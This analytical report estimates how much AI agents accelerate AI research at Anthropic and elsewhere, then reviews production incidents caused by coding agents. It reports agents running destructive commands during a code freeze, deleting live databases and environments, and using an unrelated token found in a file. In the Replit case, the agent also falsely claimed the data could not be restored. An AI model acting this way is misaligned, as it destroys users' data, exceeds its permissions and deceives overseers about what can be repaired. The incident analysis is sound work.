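Here Y is the value of a researcher's output, C is the amount of code, W is the amount of other work, such as planning and writing, and β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. If code grows M-fold and other work stays the same, output grows by a factor of M^β. Kwa takes β as one half, roughly the median of what people told him was reasonable. With M = 8, the researcher speed-up is the square root of 8, or 2.83.

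Amdahl's law would cap the speed-up at 2, but it assumes that code and other work stay in fixed proportions. If they did, the amount of code could not have more than doubled, so an eightfold rise means that researchers now do a different mix of work.

### Testing the assumptions

Cobb–Douglas assumes that code can replace other work to a moderate degree. Kwa shows that this assumption hardly affects the estimated speed-up. If code is a poor substitute, researchers would shift their time to other tasks and spend only 17% of it on code. To produce eight times as much code, they must then have become about 23 times faster at writing it, and the overall speed-up would be 2.75. If code is a good substitute, they would spend 83% of their time on it and need to be only 4.8 times faster, and the overall speed-up would be 2.91. The result barely changes because the eightfold rise already reflects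 how people chose to spend their time.

Kwa also drops the assumption that AI speeds up all code equally. If it helps much more with low-stakes code than with important code, his estimate falls to between 2.33 and 2.66, still above 2.

The value of a line of code is a weaker point. Developers in METR's 2025 trial wrote 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold rise to about 4.4, and Kwa's model with two kinds of code then gives a speed-up of 1.84 to 2.08. He doubts that wordiness explains much more than that, because output kept rising although newer models were not noticeably wordier than earlier ones. Anthropic's output per person was 2.5 times the baseline in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, and rose to 5.8 and then 8 times within two quarters. His argument is fair for the later rise, but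 it doesn't show how wordy the code was before then.

Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's at METR, thinks a speed-up of 2 is plausible but that Kwa puts too much weight on one number. Rush suggests that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5-fold. The table applies the Cobb–Douglas formula to that figure and to the other two, for different shares of time spent coding before AI:

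| Real increase in useful code | Coding was 30% of the job | Coding was 50% | Coding was 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-fold (every line counts) | 1.9 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 4.4-fold (allowing for wordiness) | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 2.5-fold (Rush's figure) | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 |

Even if every line counts, the result stays above 2 only if researchers spent more than a third of their time coding, and nobody outside Anthropic knows whether they did. The model also assumes that people divide their time sensibly, but Kwa admits that writing code with AI can be fun and that METR's own staff use it to build things they would never have written by hand.

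His assumption that AI speeds up only coding makes his estimate too low. If other work became 1.3 times faster, the estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Anthropic has some evidence that AI can speed up other work. Its agents worked on an open research problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

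Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, but based on the table, 1.6 looks about as defensible. Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing how its researchers spent their time before and after they started using agents, and how much of the new code is still in use.

Staff estimates are higher but inconclusive. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median estimate was that they produced four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, a fourfold gain would leave Anthropic as well off as if it had no AI but its staff did four hours of work in every hour, including in meetings. Redwood Research thinks a gain that large is very unlikely. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026)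 found that a similar staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

### METR's assessment from inside

Merged code and staff opinions are evidence about effort, but METR also looked at whether Anthropic's models were improving faster. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data.

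The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty within one way of analysing the data. When METR varied its analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Adding models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, making the later rise look steeper, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier estimate was about 1.7 and that including Anthropic's recent unreleased models raised it to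 1.9.

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

This estimate can be compared with Kwa's argument using a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, which Kwa's article quotes. Under this rule, the pace of research grows with the researcher speed-up raised to the power 0.55, with computing power accounting for the rest. To raise the pace 1.7-fold, researchers would have to be about 2.6 times as fast, which is close to Kwa's central estimate. But if the true acceleration is 1.4, they would have to be only about 1.7 times as fast. The agreement is encouraging but partly luck, since the exponent is a guess and the inputs are uncertain.

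METR writes that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" and said it did so to avoid helping its competitors. The redacted material, which readers can't check, includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Bot Mutiny reports that, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR took no payment but accepted free tokens. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague reviewed that person's work.

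Anthropic was also less certain in private than in public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of an August report. The public version said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. From the private data, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

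The exact figure matters because a doubling attributable to AI is a threshold in Anthropic's own safety policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) interprets METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. In its stock market filing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models from July had already crossed its early warning threshold. Anthropic has reasons to favor either a high or a low figure, since a high one impresses investors and customers but also has consequences under its own rules.

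These findings all concern benchmarks with clear answers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, doubts that they carry over to more complex work, though he considers the central result significant. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration within a year, but also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

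### An advertising product and a rewritten runtime

At a conference in November, OpenAI's Brian Yang described how a team built the advertising product in ChatGPT with Codex agents and no human-written code. According to the headline of InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026), it is a $100 million product built in six weeks.

The engineers managed agents. They set up several layers of tests so that one kind of check could catch a fault that another missed. They ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated environments that limit the damage from a mistaken command. They also reviewed pull requests in batches, which is one answer to the problem that He and colleagues measured, because a reviewer who reads related changes together needs to learn the background only once. Batching works less well if the batches get so large that people skim them.

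Yang admitted two kinds of failure, unsafe actions by agents and code "slop", which is low-quality output produced in bulk. Tests tend not to catch slop if the code works. He advised other companies to adopt the method gradually.

A new product like this has no older version for agents to compare their work with, which makes the project more impressive than a translation in one way. People had to decide what an advertiser should see and which adverts may appear beside a conversation, and the tests could only check those decisions. The six weeks can't be converted into a speed-up factor, because nobody knows how long the same team would have taken by hand. OpenAI also sells Codex, and suppliers' engineers tend to give conference talks about projects that went well.

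GitHub's project is more like Bun's. It moved the runtime of its Copilot agent, the software that runs the agent's sessions, from TypeScript to Rust in about three and a half months. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) summarises the account by Stephen Toub, an engineer at Microsoft, which owns GitHub. The team wanted programs in six languages to be able to include the runtime directly, without loading the JavaScript engine it depended on. The new runtime has over 800,000 lines of Rust, and GitHub reports large gains in start-up time and memory use.

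One engineer led most of the work, with support from a team. By Toub's accounting, it cost about $120,000 in tokens and took three weeks of his time. He estimates that before agents, a whole team would have needed a year or two, which implies a calendar speed-up of 3.4 to 6.9 times.

The saving in labour is harder to estimate. If "a whole team" means five engineers at $100 an hour, a year of their work would cost about $1 million, roughly eight times the combined cost of the tokens and Toub's three weeks. But other people also worked on the project, and if two of them spent the whole three and a half months on it, the ratio drops to about four. The saving is large in both cases, but it depends on an estimate by someone whose employer sells the tool.

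At GitHub, unlike at Bun, agents translated one component per pull request, straight into the main codebase. The team shipped 135 releases along the way, more than one a day, while Bun's users waited 14 weeks for a stable version. Small steps let a team find out quickly which change caused a fault, but they require keeping two languages working together for months, which Sumner had rejected for Bun.

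Engineer's Codex warns that agents rewriting an old program miss its hidden behaviour, even though the old program serves as the specification. Frequent releases help because users find the broken behaviour soon after the change that caused it, but this also means that users do some of the testing.

Companies that don't sell coding agents have less reason to exaggerate what the agents can do. A core team of six engineers at Shopify rebuilt the company's Shop app in 12 weeks, which Engineer's Codex cites as a rewrite that AI made worth doing. At 40 hours a week, that is 2,880 hours of skilled work, far more supervision than Toub's three weeks. Shopify still isn't neutral, because it has told staff that using AI well is a basic expectation of their jobs. But its figure includes the engineers' time, which sellers of these tools often leave vague in their announcements.

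## Failures in live systems

An agent can do little harm on its own copy of the code, which engineers can discard, but much more on a production system, the live version that customers use and that holds their data. In the best-documented production failures, the damage came from a command the agent ran, not from a bug in code it had written.

### A database deleted during a code freeze

Replit sells an online service where people describe an application in plain language and an agent builds and runs it. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin spent over 100 hours using it to build an app for SaaStr, his community for software companies. He had declared a code freeze, which bars all changes, but the agent ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies. By SaaStr's account, the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters.

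80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* quotes the agent's message that it had "panicked" and run `npm run db:push` without permission. A command with that name usually changes a database's structure to match the program's code, which can destroy data. The agent also falsely claimed that it had destroyed every earlier version of the database and that nobody could restore the data. Lemkin got his data back.

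Press reports such as Fortune (2025) relied on Lemkin's own posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, supported the main point by calling the deletion "unacceptable". The Stack was more critical of Lemkin, pointing out that Replit's quick-start guide explained how to restore an earlier version, including the database, so he didn't have to take the agent's word on whether that was possible. It also questioned whether a hastily built test project should be called "production".

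Lemkin had not realised that Replit used a single database for development and live use. A human developer could have wiped it with the same command, thinking it affected only a test copy, but few hired developers would have run it after eleven warnings.

### Amazon's disputed outages

Amazon's case is harder to judge because most of the evidence is inside the company. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had a 13-hour interruption in December 2025. According to GeekWire's summary, four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior employee called the outages linked to AI tools "small but entirely foreseeable".

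Amazon blamed user error, saying someone had misconfigured a role (a set of permissions). It says the interruption affected one service, which shows customers what they are spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted it about the problem. Amazon also says any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same thing. It denies that AI tools caused a second AWS outage, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the event happened elsewhere in the company.

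The two accounts do not necessarily conflict. Amazon's statement doesn't address whether Kiro decided to delete the environment, and the wrong permissions explain only why it could. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that the tools had an operator's permissions and that AWS did not require a second person to approve such changes until after the incident. A careless engineer with the same permissions could have done the same damage. Ordinary automation can do worse. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that AWS blamed a 15-hour outage two months earlier on a bug in its automation software.

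In March 2026, Amazon's online store had four severe incidents in a week. During one of them, shoppers couldn't pay or see prices for six hours. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that an internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in incidents going back months, and that someone deleted the phrase before the meeting the document was prepared for. The executive in charge wrote that Amazon would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the store.

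Amazon says none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that one, an engineer followed bad advice the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The deleted phrase suggests that somebody at Amazon suspected a wider problem, but it isn't evidence of what caused any particular outage.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the company's founder, Crane, describes in detail what happened on 24 April 2026. An agent in Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. Its login details did not match, and it tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume.

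The agent needed a token, a key that authorises commands, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to manage web addresses, but it also gave full access to PocketOS's account at Railway, the company that hosted the database. A single nine-second request deleted the live data and appeared to delete the backups too.

The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of who they were. Crane had restored a backup that was three months old, and he spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported.

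Crane blames both Cursor and Railway. Cursor's instructions told the agent not to run destructive commands unless the user asked, and Railway carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's side and concedes much of this. Volumes deleted on Railway's website stayed recoverable for 48 hours, but deletions through its API, the interface that programs use, took effect at once. Crane says every Railway token had full powers, while Abdelwahab says narrower ones existed but the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious.

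Many people online blamed Crane himself, according to *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026). He did keep the token where an agent could read it, and he had no recent backup outside Railway. But Railway had already seen the danger eleven days earlier, when another customer lost a volume. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum about that loss, an employee explained that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. The thread doesn't show whether a person or an agent requested the deletion.

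In July a developer had a similar accident with a newer model, Claude Opus 5. The model mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, according to Antipov (2026), *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, a Russian news report. Backups restored only part of the data.

The Replit, PocketOS and Opus 5 agents all wrote admissions of fault. These are poor evidence of why the agents acted as they did, because a model writes such an explanation afterwards from the session record. The logged commands are much better evidence of what the agents did.

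### Would a person have done the same?

Abdelwahab thinks an agent's mistakes differ from a person's because someone who types a command knows why, while an agent works from an interpretation of its task that can drift. People also usually understand that "production" means a running business, and they tend to stop and ask for help when they notice an error, whereas an agent often carries on. The argument comes from a company that had just lost a customer's data, but it fits the PocketOS case. An engineer might well have deleted the wrong volume, but it would be much stranger for one to search unrelated files for a key to do it with.

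So the error was possible for a person in all these cases, but in some of them it was much less likely. The extent of the damage depended mostly on what the agent could reach, and that is largely what the companies changed:

| Company | What made the damage possible | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | one database for development and live use | separate databases, with the agent restricted to the development one by default |
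| Amazon (Kiro) | a role with the wrong permissions and no required second reviewer | mandatory peer review for access to production |
| Railway | a token with access to the whole account, and immediate deletion through the API | a 48-hour delay on all deletions, with backups kept for longer too |

Replit's current design lets the agent read live data only through a copy it can't alter. Restrictions like this one and the guard Weber added to her grading application don't depend on the agent following instructions.

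### The outages of November 2026

Over five days in mid-November, seven large organisations had major outages, including the Federal Aviation Administration, which stopped departures across the United States for over four hours, and Microsoft, whose email service failed. Allen (2026), in *Yes, all these tech outages are absolutely related*, blames the outages on executives who replaced veteran developers with AI-written code.

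Microsoft gave a different explanation. Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, reports that the company ruled out AI agents as a cause and traced the failure to a fix it had shipped in July. The fix contained a bug that locked up servers under a certain type of load, and it was in the live system for more than three months before it caused trouble. Woodruff still worries about unreviewed AI code, since ordinary review missed this bug.

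AI seems to have played an indirect part in some of the other outages. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, quotes a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner who linked the bank outages, and one at the National Security Agency, to badly applied security patches. AI models now find security flaws so quickly that staff have to install many more fixes, with less time to test each one. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff on this work. It isn't clear who wrote the faulty patches, or whether the people who approved them had good information from the AI tools. An outage of this kind would not be evidence of poor engineering by an AI agent, though a careless list of "AI incidents" would include it.

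### Why incident lists can't give a failure rate

Researchers have begun to collect such cases systematically. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) contains 487 records of events disclosed since 2022, including the Replit deletion, and separates real harm from demonstrations. Of the 199 incidents in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), only 72 caused real-world harm. Another 89 were attacks that researchers demonstrated on products, 28 came from developers' own evaluations and 10 were attack campaigns. Data loss was the most common real-world harm, with 32 cases. Coding agents account for 67 of the 199 incidents, more than any other type of agent, but they are also among the most widely used.

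A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of times people used the tool. A list of incidents includes only some of the failures and doesn't show how often people used the tool, because they rarely report sessions where nothing went wrong. Suppose a list holds 100 incidents and only one in ten incidents becomes public, so 1,000 happened. The failure rate would be one in 1,000 if agents ran a million sessions, but one in a million if they ran a billion.

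Incident lists also repeat the errors of their sources. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), an entry that an AI system wrote from press coverage, attributes the March outages to poorly reviewed AI-generated code. Amazon denies this.

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) analysed reported failures of coding agents and found that nearly 60% caused high or critical damage and about 31% involved data loss. In one case, an assistant deleted 3,421 lines of working code over eight hours and added 555 lines that did not work. People rarely report failures that they fix in a minute, so a collection like this will overrepresent serious ones.

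*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) examined 20,574 real sessions, whether or not anything went wrong in them, for episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer wanted. Most episodes did no lasting damage, but 1,372 did, or about one for every 15 sessions. Three-quarters of those were broken builds and similar faults that developers had to repair before continuing. Eleven episodes, 0.07% of all episodes, were in the most serious category, which includes publishing a release without confirmation and deleting uncommitted work.

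Eleven cases in 20,574 sessions is about one in 1,900. A team that ran 100 sessions each working day would see one roughly every four weeks. The figure may be too low, because a record of a session can't include a fault that appears months later, as Microsoft's did. There is no matching figure for people, so we can't say whether agents are more dangerous than engineers until someone counts how often engineers delete the wrong thing in the same amount of work.

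Surveys of companies have a similar weakness. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI code causes real world production outages*, covers a report in which four in five organisations said they had suffered outages because of AI code. That sounds alarming, but the share of organisations with *at least one* outage depends heavily on how much code they release. If every organisation made n changes with AI, and each change had the same independent chance p of causing an outage, then

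1 − (1 − p)^n = 0.8

With 100 changes each, p would be 1.6%. With 10,000 changes each, it would be 0.016%. The survey result is consistent with both rates. Most organisations also had outages long before AI wrote any of their code.

### Comparing defects and upkeep

There is little evidence on the better question of whether AI-written code has more faults than human code written for the same purpose, and how much work it takes to maintain. In Borg's experiment, developers who inherited AI-assisted code changed it about as fast as those who inherited code written without AI, but the task was one feature in a small application. He and colleagues found that the share of pull requests later reverted fell slightly as AI use grew, though reverts don't capture faults that nobody has noticed. Bun's 19 known regressions would be easier to judge if three engineers had translated the same program by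 hand and their regressions had been counted too.

SaaStr asserts that companies often find AI-built applications hard to understand and extend once the first version is running. That is plausible, and the maintainers' verdicts that METR collected lend it some support. But SaaStr gives no figures, and those maintainers judged the changes before anyone had to work with the resulting code.

Abandoned projects would also be useful evidence, but companies have little reason to announce them. The sphere-packing proofs by Math, Inc. are a rare public example, because the human team that threw the code away explained why. Lin also restructured Cursor's browser after deciding that the first design could not be extended into a full browser. Neither was a product with paying customers, where abandoning the code would cost the most.

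A good comparison would take similar changes to the same codebase, some by engineers and some by agents, and hide the author from reviewers. It would count the faults and hours of repair for at least a year, since a bug like the one in Microsoft's July fix can go months before the right conditions trigger it. By then, companies would be using newer models than the ones studied.
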